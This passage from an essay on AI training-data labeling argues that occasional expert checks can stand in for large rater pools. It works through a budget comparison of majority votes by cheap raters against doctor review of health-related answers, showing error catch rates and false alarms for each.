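Human labels might become unnecessary if AI could predict them. In the comments on a post by Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, a reader argued that a committee need not meet if an AI can accurately predict its decisions. Bridgers asked how anyone would know the predictions were accurate, and argued that finding out would take some form of human input. That seems right to me, but it supports having careful people check the AI from time to time, not keeping thousands of raters.

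### One budget, spent four ways

Suppose a company has $4,000 to check 1,000 answers, which contain 40 easy errors and ten hard ones. Raters cost $15 an hour and doctors $150. Both take five minutes per answer, so a rater's check costs $1.25 and a doctor's costs $12.50. Raters catch 80 percent of the easy errors and 30 percent of the hard ones, but also flag 4 percent of the correct answers. Doctors catch 90 percent of both kinds of error and flag no correct answers. The 200 answers about health contain all ten hard errors and eight of the easy ones.

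| How the company spends the money | Cost | Easy errors caught, of 40 | Hard errors caught, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three raters check every answer and the majority decides | $3,750 | 36 | 2 |
| A doctor checks 320 answers chosen at random | $4,000 | 12 | 3 |
| Two raters check every answer, and a doctor checks whatever either one flags | $3,975 | 35 | 5 |
| A doctor checks the 200 health answers and one rater checks each of the others | $3,500 | 33 | 9 |

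Sorting the answers by subject catches four times as many hard errors as a vote of three raters, and costs less. It works because anyone can tell that an answer is about health, even if they can't tell that it is dangerous. But it also raises about 31 false alarms, compared with about four for the vote. If only half of the hard errors were in the health answers, sorting by subject would still catch six of the ten.

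Cheap judgments can be the better buy for training data. If raters pick the better of two answers 70 percent of the time and err independently, the majority vote of nine raters is right about 90 percent of the time. The nine raters cost $11.25 in total, while a doctor who is right 90 percent of the time costs $12.50. But extra raters won't help with the swollen calf if most of them make the same mistake.

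The 90 percent figure for doctors is the most doubtful number here, because the physicians in Biro and colleagues' study caught at most about a third of the planted errors. If the company's doctors did no better, sorting by subject would catch about three hard errors and 28 easy ones. That is fewer in total than three raters would catch, even though the company had spent $2,500 on doctors.
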